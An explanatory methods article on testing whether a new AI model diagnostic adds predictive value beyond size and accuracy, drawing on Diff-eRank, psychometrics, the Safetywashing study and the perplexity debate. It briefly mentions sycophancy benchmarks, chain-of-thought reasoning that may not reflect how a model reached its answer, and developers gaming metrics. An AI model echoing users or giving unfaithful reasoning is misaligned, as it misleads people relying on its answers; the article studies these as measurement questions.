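# How to test whether a new model diagnostic adds anything beyond size and accuracy

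## What it means for a diagnostic to add something

A model diagnostic is a number that researchers compute on one or two AI models to reveal a property or predict how a model will behave. Some diagnostics rate how well people can interpret a model's inner workings. Others compare the internal representations of two models, check whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer, or estimate how dangerous a model might be.

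Anyone who computes a new diagnostic for a model usually knows a good deal about that model already. Developers of open models publish the parameter count (the number of adjustable weights, which is what people mean by a model's size) and often the amount of computation used in training. Benchmark accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right on a standard test, is easy to look up or measure. These quantities tend to rise together, and many other measurable features of a model change with them. A new diagnostic can therefore track an outcome simply because both track size. In practice, the diagnostic adds something only if someone who already knows the model's size and accuracy can learn more from it.

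### A typical validation

Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-eRank*, wanted to measure how far training tidies up a language model's representations. A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers. Their procedure takes those lists from the last layer for every token in a sentence, centres them, scales each to the same length and computes the covariance matrix. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of that matrix sum to one, and each gives the share of the variation that lies along one direction. The effective rank is then

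$$\mathrm{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The effective rank equals $k$ when the variation spreads evenly over $k$ directions, and it falls towards 1 when nearly all of the variation lies along one direction. Diff-eRank is the effective rank of the untrained model minus that of the trained one. Wei and colleagues interpret a large difference as "noise reduction", meaning that training has removed redundant directions from the representations.

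To show that the score works, they computed it on OPT, a family of language models (a set that shares most of its training recipe and comes in several sizes). On a collection of human-written instruction texts, Diff-eRank climbed from 54.35 for the model with 125 million parameters to 89.81 for the one with 13 billion, rising at every step. The improvement in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, climbed too. So did accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, with a few outliers. They then repeated the exercise on two more families, with accuracy averaged over two benchmarks:

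| Family | Parameters | Diff-eRank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM | 270M | 114.76 | 0.618 |
| OpenELM | 450M | 115.69 | 0.652 |
| OpenELM | 1.1B | 117.53 | 0.687 |
| OpenELM | 3B | 119.40 | 0.719 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111M | 42.48 | 0.541 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 256M | 42.68 | 0.562 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 590M | 45.90 | 0.563 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 1.3B | 46.00 | 0.593 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 2.7B | 53.90 | 0.630 |
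| Cerebras-GPT | 6.7B | 67.13 | 0.671 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 13B | 77.78 | 0.706 |

Within each family, ranking the models by Diff-eRank gives the same order as ranking them by size or by accuracy.

Now imagine two people who disagree about the score. One believes that Diff-eRank captures something real about representations, which larger models have more of. The other believes it is a roundabout way of counting parameters. Both of them expect exactly these columns, so the columns can't settle the argument. And the better a validation of this sort goes, the weaker the case for needing the score, because a diagnostic that matched accuracy perfectly would be useless to anyone who had the accuracy. (It might still earn its keep where accuracy is expensive or missing. But loss needs no labelled answers either, as Wei and colleagues point out themselves.)

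The choice of layer makes the problem worse. Wei and colleagues also computed the score on other layers of the OPT models. On the first layer it fell from 73.07 to 41.83 as model size increased, and on the middle layer it dropped sharply and then climbed again. It rose steadily only on the last layer, which they took as a sign that the last layer was the reasonable place to measure. They may be right, but choosing the version of a score that grows with size can also produce a measure of size.

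The order does not hold across the two families. The smallest OpenELM model scores far above the largest Cerebras-GPT model, 114.76 against 77.78, although it is less accurate and almost fifty times smaller. Diff-eRank departs from both size and accuracy here, but that does not yet count in its favour, because the gap might reflect something interesting about OpenELM's representations or just a quirk of its architecture. Deciding between these explanations would require testing whether the score predicts some outcome other than accuracy in cases where accuracy mispredicts it, and the validation includes no such outcome.

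Wei and colleagues ran one check at a fixed size, training the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model further on Wikipedia text, first to the point they call fully trained and then into overfitting. Diff-eRank rose from 2.140 to 2.161 and then fell to 2.156, while accuracy rose from 0.332 to 0.340 and then fell to 0.336. Parameter count can't explain these changes, which is some evidence in the score's favor. But loss followed the same pattern, improving from 4.692 to 4.654 and then worsening to 4.663, so tracking loss would have revealed the same thing. Three checkpoints with accuracies less than one percentage point apart are also very little evidence.

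Later work has applied stricter tests. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined a related measure, the effective rank of the matrix that converts a model's final internal state into next-token predictions. The study trained 108 small models, varying batch size, weight decay and learning rate as well as size and data, and concluded that effective rank predicts performance but does not determine it. Some papers now control for size routinely. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), for example, reports its correlations both with and without parameter count held fixed.

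### Shoe size and reading

The University of Texas' *Mistakes in Thinking About Causation* gives a simple example of this problem. The shoe sizes of elementary school pupils correlate with their scores on a reading exam because older children have bigger feet and also read better.

Shoe size is the *diagnostic* here. The reading score is the *outcome*, which the diagnostic should predict and which has to be measured separately. Age is a *confounder*, a cause of both that makes them correlate even though neither affects the other.

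Suppose a teacher has to guess the reading scores of a hundred pupils aged six to eleven. If she knows nothing about them, she guesses the average for everybody. A list of their shoe sizes would make her guesses much better. But if she already has their birth dates, the shoe sizes don't help, because among children of the same age, those with bigger feet read no better than the rest. In this example, shoe size is the diagnostic and the birth dates are the *controls*, the quantities she already knows and that the diagnostic has to improve on. The *increment* is the improvement in her guesses when she adds the diagnostic to the controls. A diagnostic has *incremental validity* if its increment is nonzero and would turn up again with a different hundred pupils.

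If the school loses its birth records, shoe size becomes useful again as a proxy for age, even though the measurements haven't changed. Incremental validity therefore depends on the outcome and the controls as well as the diagnostic, and a claim that a score "has incremental validity" is incomplete unless it names both.

For AI models, parameter count and training compute are confounders, like age, but they are not the only ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) identifies calendar time as a prominent confounder in studies of public models. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Their architectures may not fully explain this, because over the same years developers also tuned their training data more and more towards benchmark tasks. A diagnostic that only identified recent models would therefore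 correlate with efficiency on benchmarks.

Accuracy belongs among the controls for a different reason, which is that people already have that measurement. It need not be a confounder, since a high test score probably doesn't cause a model's representations to be tidy.

### Where the requirement comes from

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when new tests of personality and ability were multiplying. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new test needs both convergent and discriminant validation. Convergent validation checks that two independent ways of measuring the same trait agree. Anyone who proposes a new trait also assumes that it differs from the traits that already have names, and discriminant validation checks that difference. A test can fail discriminant validation by correlating too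 strongly with tests of other things.

Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike had examined in 1936 alongside a test of mental alertness. The subtest on sense of humour, supposedly a part of social intelligence, correlated 0.30 and 0.31 with the social subtests on memory for names and faces and on recognising mental states, but 0.48 and 0.40 with the comprehension and vocabulary subtests of the mental alertness test. It was therefore more strongly correlated with verbal ability than with the other two social subtests, and Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data wholly failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

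In 1963, Lee Sechrest turned this demand into a practical standard and named it incremental validity. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) recounts his view that beating chance is not enough for a test intended for real use. The test should improve on predictions from information that a clinic or an employer collects anyway, at a minimum a short case history, simple biographical facts and a brief interview. Preferably, it should also improve on simpler and cheaper tests. Hunsley and Meyer warn that without such evidence, test developers can go on rearranging old questions into new scales almost endlessly.

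Scores do sometimes meet this standard. Hunsley and Meyer describe a study in which Watkins and Glutting tested whether the profile of a child's scores on intelligence subtests predicts school achievement better than the average of those scores alone. The shape of the profile added significantly to the prediction, but the scatter of the scores around their average did not.

Psychologists have been slow to apply the idea. When Garb reviewed the clinical literature in 1984, more than twenty years after Sechrest's proposal, only 32 studies met his criteria, and many commonly used measures had never been tested this way.

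### Grit and conscientiousness

Grit became popular before researchers had settled whether it added anything to existing measures. The psychologist Angela Duckworth became known for her work on it, and *Grit* (2007) defines it as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. In groups including Ivy League undergraduates, West Point cadets and spelling bee contestants, grit accounted for an average of 4% of the variance in success, a correlation of about 0.2. The paper also reported that grit was highly correlated with conscientiousness, one of the five broad traits in the standard model of personality, but still claimed that grit had incremental validity over established measures.

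Ten years later, *Much ado about grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) pooled 584 effect sizes from 88 independent samples, covering 66,807 people. Grit correlated only moderately with performance and retention, but very strongly with conscientiousness. Grit has two parts, perseverance of effort and consistency of interests. Perseverance still explained some of the variance in academic performance after controlling for conscientiousness, so whatever grit adds seems to come mostly from that part.

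Credé attributed the overlap between grit and conscientiousness to their questionnaires, which share many almost identically worded items (Iowa State University, 2016). He also found that a widely repeated claim, that West Point cadets with above-average grit were 99% more likely to finish basic training, came from a misreading of the data. The increase was closer to 3%.

The dispute continued. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* (2019) found that the part of grit not shared with conscientiousness was still associated with income and working overtime. But that part hardly predicted career engagement, where a focus on long-term goals ought to show. *New wine in an old bottle?* (2020) described the earlier evidence for grit's incremental validity as mixed at best.

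### Three questions that get confused

Much of the confusion over grit, and over diagnostics like Diff-eRank, comes from treating an answer to one of three separate questions as an answer to the others. The questions are whether the score correlates with the outcome, whether it improves prediction of the outcome beyond the controls, and whether it measures what it is named for.

Shoe size measures foot length well, and in children it correlates with reading ability, but it doesn't help predict reading ability once age is known. Similarly, even a careful proof that a diagnostic faithfully measures some property of a model is not evidence that the diagnostic adds anything beyond size and accuracy.

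A diagnostic can also add something when it has no raw correlation with the outcome, and this case is easier to overlook. Suppose reading aloud to children improves their reading, but parents do it less as their children get older and read better. In a school of mixed ages, the two effects could cancel, leaving no correlation between hours of reading aloud and reading scores. Among children of the same age, the hours would predict scores well. A researcher who rejected every diagnostic with no raw correlation would miss this relationship.

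A score can add something even if its name is wrong. In the 2019 study, grit was still linked to income after controlling for conscientiousness, but its weak link to engagement made it doubtful that what remained was devotion to long-term goals. That doubt doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict income, but it does matter to someone who wants to raise incomes by teaching grit, or to make a model safer by raising its score on a diagnostic.

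There is good published evidence that Diff-eRank correlates with size, loss and accuracy within model families. Calling what it measures "noise reduction" depends on an interpretation of the formula. We don't yet know whether the score adds anything to those three measures.

To test whether a diagnostic adds anything, a researcher starts on paper by stating the claim, choosing the controls, and checking whether the diagnostic's formula already includes accuracy or size. The researcher then estimates how much the diagnostic adds beyond the controls, allowing for poorly measured controls and for panels of few, closely related models. Comparing models of equal size and, where feasible, running experiments provides a stricter test of any remaining increment. If the increment holds up, the researcher then considers whether it is large enough to justify computing the diagnostic.

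## State the claim and choose the controls

The claim "Diff-eRank reveals how well a model has learned" is too vague to test. A testable version is that, for an engineer choosing among open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, Diff-eRank predicts better than parameter count and ordinary accuracy how much accuracy a model loses on misspelled questions. This version specifies the outcome, units, controls and use, and the researcher should write it down before computing anything.

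The units are what the researcher counts as separate observations. They can be models, checkpoints (copies of one model saved at successive points in training), layers or test items, and the choice determines which controls matter. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of unit in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They gave 41 open models 192 short passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it. In half of the passages, the first character sees the move. The model then completes a sentence about where the first character thinks the object is or will look for it.

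Trott and colleagues compared passages within each model to test whether that model responds to what the character knows, and 14 of the 41 models passed. Parameter count can't confound this comparison because it is the same for all 192 passages. They also compared models with each other to find out which do better. That comparison had 41 observations, and model size was an obvious possible confound. Comparing checkpoints from one training run holds size constant again, but the amount of training text and the loss both change.

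A diagnostic can work for one unit of analysis and fail for another. For example, a confidence score might identify the questions a model will get wrong but not help decide which of two models is more accurate.

What counts as already known depends on how the diagnostic will be used. An engineer choosing between finished models can look up their benchmark results, but a team deciding halfway through a training run whether to continue has only the results so far. Final accuracy would therefore be an unfair control for a diagnostic meant to help that team.

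### Shared questions and shared graders

If the diagnostic and the outcome share test questions, prompts or a grader, they can correlate for that reason alone. Suppose a language model grades both how faithful other models' written reasoning is and how trustworthy their answers are, and it gives higher scores to long, confident text. If this bias accounts for 30% of the variance in each score, and the scores have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.30. Controlling for parameter count won't remove much of that correlation unless larger models write longer answers. The diagnostic will then seem to add something beyond size, even though the correlation comes from the grader's bias.

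The questions a diagnostic uses can also tie its scores to general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined AdvGLUE, a robustness test that takes questions from the general language benchmark GLUE and adds typos, paraphrases and other distractions. AdvGLUE scores had a 65.5% correlation with general capability, compared with 61.7% for the original GLUE questions, so the distractions had barely changed what the questions measured. (A version with stronger attacks had a lower correlation, 45.8%.) Grit and conscientiousness overlapped for a similar reason.

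As a quick check, the researcher can compute the diagnostic on a random half of the questions and the outcome on the other half, then swap the halves. This removes the effect of a model's luck with particular questions, including any that leaked into its training data. The halves may still share a topic or answer format, and removing that effect requires measuring the outcome on a different dataset, with different prompts and preferably a different grader.

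### Size, tokens and compute

Parameter count is the easiest control to obtain for open models. Researchers normally use its logarithm because performance tends to rise with proportional increases in size rather than absolute ones. Trott and colleagues predicted each model's accuracy on the false-belief passages from log parameters, log training tokens and whether the developer had instruction-tuned the model (trained it further to follow requests). Together, these three predictors explained 44% of the variance in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.44$). Only log parameters had a significant coefficient. Each tenfold increase in size was associated with about 8 percentage points more accuracy.

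This gives us a baseline for a new diagnostic. A measure of mental-state reasoning that correlated at 0.6 with accuracy on this panel would explain 36% of the variance, which is less than the three facts from the models' documentation explain. Those facts leave 56% of the variance unexplained, so a new diagnostic could still improve on them. The most accurate model, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, beat the 32-billion-parameter version.

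The weak results for tokens and tuning don't justify dropping these controls in other studies. Developers often train a whole family on much the same text, so in a panel of five families the effect of tokens is hard to separate from other differences between the families. Tuning can also change how a diagnostic behaves. Ren and colleagues analysed base and chat models separately, and the correlation between capability and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 69.7% in the base models and 81.2% in the chat models.

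Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights, so their size can be measured by total or active parameters. Mixtral 8x22B has about 141 billion parameters, of which about 39 billion are active for any one token. It is twice as large as Llama-3 70B by total parameters but little more than half as large by active parameters. Active parameters better reflect how much computation a model uses, while total parameters better reflect how much it can store. If the panel includes both mixture-of-experts and dense models, it is safest to run the analysis with each measure of size.

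Training compute combines size with the amount of text. The usual estimate is

$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (active ones, in a mixture-of-experts model) and $D$ the number of training tokens. Compute can correct the ranking that size alone would give. In Ren and colleagues' panel the chat version of Llama-3 8B got a higher capability score than that of Falcon 40B, 1.10 against 0.54, with a fifth of the parameters. Meta had trained it on about fifteen times as much text, which works out at about three times the compute.

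If you estimate compute with this formula, a regression that includes parameters, tokens and compute has one redundant variable. Taking logarithms gives $\log C = \log 6 + \log N + \log D$, so any two of the three determine the third.

### Release date and developer

Models trained with equal compute can differ in ability. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) regressed 809 language models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, against log compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, release period for 3% to 10%, depending on which models they included, and developer for 14% to 34%.

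Release date mattered more than those percentages suggest. Matching the latest period's scores in the earliest period would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. The differences between developers were even larger. DeepSeek got an estimated 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got an estimated 60.5 times as much. A diagnostic that only recognised Microsoft's models would therefore improve predictions of benchmark scores that are based on compute.

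That is the argument for including developer as a control, but each developer needs its own coefficient, and a panel of twenty models is too small to estimate ten of them reliably. Even with all three controls, much of the variation remained. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for period, those at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A diagnostic that could explain some of the remaining variation would be useful.

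### Loss and the argument over perplexity

Pretraining loss reflects a model's size and the quantity and quality of its training text, because all three affect how well the model predicts the next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and as a basis for shared safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI released perplexity figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI measured these figures on held-out data from its own codebase.

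Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and agreeing that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from OpenAI's graph that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

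Pachocki and Kaplan were debating limits on AI development, but the same facts affect the choice of controls. Loss is an excellent control for base models, but for finished models it doesn't capture changes made after pretraining. A diagnostic that only detected reinforcement learning would therefore appear to add a great deal beyond loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. He used two predictors, the loss of the underlying base model and the release date, which together explained 90% of the variance. At a fixed loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. Release date therefore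 captured a lot that loss did not in this small panel, presumably because it stands in for better post-training. After these two controls, a diagnostic that claims to predict capability in such models has about a tenth of the variance left to explain.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, similarly pairs capability trends with compute data to estimate how much progress came from more compute and how much from better software.

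Loss also needs care when compared across model families, because different models split text into different tokens, and a model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Ivanov normalised his figures to remove this difference and used text from after every model's knowledge cutoff. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself acknowledges four difficulties, including comparison across companies. The paper adds that developers could game the measure, since a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would have a terrible loss on ordinary English. It is unlikely to be built, but milder quirks of the same kind can distort loss as a control.

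### One score for capability

Accuracy on a task that matches the outcome is usually the strongest control. If the outcome is accuracy on misspelled questions, the control is accuracy on the same kind of questions spelled correctly. But a single benchmark has its own quirks, and some outcomes have no obvious matching task. In those cases, the natural choice is a capability score, which pools many benchmarks. Ren and colleagues built one from 12 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics to find out how many AI safety benchmarks simply track general ability. Their method has four steps.

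1. Put the results in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
2. Find the first principal component. This is the set of benchmark weights $w_1, \dots, w_b$, with squares summing to one, that makes the weighted total vary as much as possible from model to model.
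3. Give each model $i$ its weighted total, $s_i = \sum_j B_{ij} w_j$, as its capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and correlate the two rankings (Spearman's correlation).

The first component captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. It is tempting to take this as the discovery of a general intelligence in language models, but it mostly restates how strongly the benchmarks agree. If $b$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component captures a share of

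$$\frac{1 + (b-1)\,r}{b}$$

Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between the capability benchmarks for chat models. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives 0.70, almost exactly the value they found. Equal correlations would also give equal weights, so a plain average of the standardised results would probably work nearly as well.

Here are some of their results for chat models. They reversed scores where necessary so that higher always means safer.

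| Safety benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of models that outperform people | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Freedom from social stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
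| GCG | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate about that strongly with general capability. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with it, so a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

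*Safetywashing* treats negative correlations as a different matter. That is right for its purpose, because developers can't make their models look safer merely by scaling up if larger models do worse on the benchmark. For incremental validity, the sign makes no difference. A model's capability score predicts its WMDP result about as well as its QuALITY result, but in the opposite direction. Sycophancy has a −66.8% correlation with capability, so it overlaps with capability more than the label "safety benchmark with a low correlation" would suggest.

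### What the correlations can't settle

These correlations depend on the models in the panel as well as on the benchmarks. Ren and colleagues' chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and a wide range of capability makes any correlation with capability look strong. Under the usual assumptions of linear regression, a correlation of 0.82 would fall to about 0.58 in a panel with half the spread in capability. An engineer choosing between five models of similar capability has a similarly narrow panel.

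Training practices can also affect these correlations. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, which would correlate safety scores with capability even if neither affected the other. If developers removed dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for WMDP could weaken or change sign. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as developers adopt new training techniques.

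The link between compute and capability shows how much the panel can matter. Among Ren and colleagues' 27 base models the rank correlation between the two was 96.5%, which would make one of them nearly redundant as a control. In the much larger and more varied collection that Mertens and colleagues studied, compute accounted for only a third of the variation in benchmark scores. (They used a different benchmark and a different statistic, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

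A high correlation with capability also does not prove that the increment is zero. Suppose a diagnostic correlates at 0.82 with capability, and capability correlates at 0.5 with the rate of user complaints. If the diagnostic adds nothing beyond capability, it should correlate with complaints at $0.82 \times 0.5 = 0.41$. If the actual correlation is 0.6, adding the diagnostic to capability raises the explained variance from 25% to 36%. This increase comes from the fairly small part of the diagnostic that capability doesn't predict.

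A low correlation with a control also doesn't prove that a diagnostic is any good, as Ren and colleagues say, because a random number would pass the same test. Their method measures the overlap between a diagnostic and a control, but without a separate outcome it can't measure what the diagnostic adds beyond the control. It is still a good first check, because a large overlap means the panel will have to be large or well chosen to detect any added value.

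### Separating size from ability

Capability scores depend a good deal on model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate the two using the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Across models, the average correlation between any two tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each task's scores from the logarithm of parameter count. After subtracting these predictions from the scores, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

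Size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but not most of it. The remaining 0.48 could reflect training text, tuning, general ability or all of these, because Kearns removed only the effect of parameter count. A diagnostic that adds information beyond parameter count may therefore just be measuring the part of general ability that parameter count doesn't capture. Ruling this out requires controlling for a capability score as well.

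Kearns went on to fit what he calls the structured capabilities model. A standard factor model, the kind that psychologists use for intelligence tests, explains the scores by a few hidden abilities and has no place for size. Kearns lets size feed into the abilities:

$$B' = L\,[\,w \log n\,] + E$$

Here $n$ holds the parameter counts, and $w$ sets how strongly each ability grows with size. The loadings $L$ give the weight of each ability in each task, and $E$ is error. $B'$ is the table of scores after a transformation that corrects for guessing and lets performance follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. Each model's abilities can still differ from what its size predicts.

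The standard factor model, fitted to untransformed scores, found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. This factor correlated moderately with log size ($R^2 = 0.47$), and Kearns argues that it is best understood as a proxy for scale. The structured model instead found three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They roughly cover simple counting and parsing, tasks that need common sense, and problems with many steps, respectively.

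The general factor seems to disappear mostly because of the S-shaped curve, not because size was included. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores but without size, and its factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The three factors still correlate with size, so even a well-built set of abilities doesn't replace parameter count as a control.

The structured model did score better than the factor model on two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, although the factor model fitted slightly better in absolute terms. When Kearns used the structured model to predict the highest scores on a task he had left out, its average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the structured model and principal components was not statistically significant. The much larger error for size alone is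 another reason not to use parameter count as the only control.

### When nobody knows the size

The makers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, token counts or details of tuning, which is partly why Trott and colleagues chose open models. A researcher who needs closed models in the panel can run the analysis twice. The first run includes only models of known size and controls for size, as Ren and colleagues did when they calculated compute correlations for the 21 of their 26 chat models with usable estimates. The second run includes every model and controls for things anyone can measure or look up, such as accuracy, capability score, release date and developer. The claim about size then covers only the models in the first run.

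Guessing a model's training compute is risky. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and that many took far fewer.

If outsiders overestimate every model's size by the same factor, the error is harmless because it only adds a constant on a logarithmic scale. But if they overestimate only one company's models, those models look inefficient, and a diagnostic that happens to score them differently will appear to explain the inefficiency. A researcher who has to guess sizes should check whether the diagnostic still adds predictive value at both the lowest and the highest plausible values. Inferring size from benchmark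 scores is worse than leaving size out, because the inferred size is just a second capability score.

### Controls that do damage

It might seem safest to control for everything available. For a claim about causes, that is a mistake. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl sort controls by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and they show that some controls create bias where there was none. Three small diagrams cover most of what a study of diagnostics will meet:

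- **Confounder:** diagnostic ← size → outcome
- **Mediator:** diagnosed property → accuracy → outcome
- **Collider:** diagnosed property → release ← outcome

In the confounder diagram, model size causes both the diagnostic and the outcome. Controlling for size removes the misleading correlation this creates, just as controlling for age removes the correlation between children's shoe size and reading ability.

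In the mediator diagram, the property affects the outcome through accuracy. For example, tidier representations might make a model more accurate, and more accurate models might draw fewer complaints. Comparing models of equal accuracy then hides the effect, because the property works by changing accuracy.

The collider is less intuitive. Suppose a company trains 100 models, half of which have interpretable representations and half of which are safe, and the two qualities are unrelated. Then 25 models have both qualities, 25 have neither, and 50 have exactly one. If the company releases every model with at least one of the qualities, it releases 75. Half of the 50 interpretable models are safe, but so are all 25 of the others, because the company held back the models with neither quality. A researcher who studies only released models will conclude that interpretable models are less likely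 to be safe. Restricting the panel to released models conditions on release, even if the researcher never enters it into a regression.

Accuracy can be a collider too. Suppose tidy representations raise accuracy, and heavy training on benchmark-style questions also raises accuracy but makes a model brittle in real use. Among models with the same accuracy, those with tidy representations reached that accuracy with less benchmark training, so they will be less brittle. Tidiness will then predict robustness even if it has no effect on it. This kind of increment is still usable for choosing a model, at least while training practices stay the same, but making a model's representations tidier would not make it more robust.

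### Does controlling for accuracy remove a real effect?

People who propose diagnostics often object to controlling for accuracy because they see it as a mediator. They argue that if the property a diagnostic measures makes models better, it will add nothing once accuracy is held fixed, because the control removes the effect the test was meant to find.

For a claim about prediction the objection has no force, because the engineer already has the accuracy figures, whatever the causal story.

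The objection may be correct as a claim about causes, but it is very hard to confirm from correlations. Suppose that tidiness correlates with accuracy at 0.6, accuracy correlates with the outcome at 0.5, and tidiness correlates with the outcome at 0.3. Since $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, no correlation between tidiness and the outcome remains after controlling for accuracy. We would see these correlations if tidiness raised accuracy and accuracy improved the outcome, but also if tidiness were only an indirect measure of accuracy and influenced nothing. Tidying a model's representations would improve the outcome in the first case and do nothing in the second. More data of this kind cannot distinguish the two cases, and the same objection could be raised on behalf of any diagnostic that adds nothing beyond the controls, including a useless one.

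The practical solution is to report how much the diagnostic improves prediction over each of two sets of controls. The first contains only what was fixed before the property could have had any effect, such as parameters, training tokens, release date and developer. The second adds accuracy or a capability score. A diagnostic that improves on both sets passes the stricter test for prediction. If it improves on only the first, the property might affect the outcome through accuracy, or the diagnostic might merely reflect accuracy. Only an experiment that changes the property itself can distinguish the two. If the diagnostic improves on neither set, controlling for a mediator can't explain the failure, because the first set doesn't include accuracy.

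Pretraining loss belongs with the possible mediators if the diagnosed property could affect learning, which is likely for any property of a model's representations. Instruction tuning belongs with the possible confounders if the researcher measures the property after tuning, because tuning may have shaped both the property and the outcome. If the researcher measures the property in the base model, it might influence how well tuning works, which makes the tuned model's quality a possible mediator. A list of "standard controls" can't replace a causal diagram because a control's role can change with when the property is measured.

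Controls are simpler to choose when the claim is about prediction. They can include any quantity the user will have when making the decision, whether it is a confounder, a mediator or a collider, but nothing that arrives later. The resulting coefficient doesn't estimate a causal effect, which isn't necessary for prediction.

Whatever the kind of claim, the researcher should fix the controls before looking at the results. Log parameters, compute, tokens, loss, accuracy on the task, capability score, instruction tuning, release date and developer are all candidates, and these nine can form 512 different sets. Someone who tries enough of them will probably find one that makes the diagnostic look good.

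## Check whether accuracy is built into the score

Some diagnostics correlate with accuracy because of how their formulas work. For example, a score that counts matching answers will be higher for more accurate models, because two right answers to a question always match, while two wrong ones often differ. A researcher can spot this kind of link from the formula, before computing the diagnostic on any model. It turns up in common measures of faithful reasoning, calibration and agreement between models.

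### Does the written reasoning change the answer?

Language models often do better on hard questions if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it, then asking for the final answer. If the answer rarely changed, the model had probably reached it before writing the reasoning.

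Running these tests on models of many sizes would have taken a lot of computing, so they used a shortcut for that comparison. They asked each of $n$ questions with and without written reasoning and counted the matches:

$$U = \frac{\text{questions with the same answer both times}}{n}$$

A high $U$ is supposed to indicate unfaithful reasoning, because the model didn't need the reasoning to get its answer. On six of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest $U$, below both smaller and larger models. Lanham and colleagues concluded that, on a given task, only models of a certain capability level, but no higher, seem to reason faithfully.

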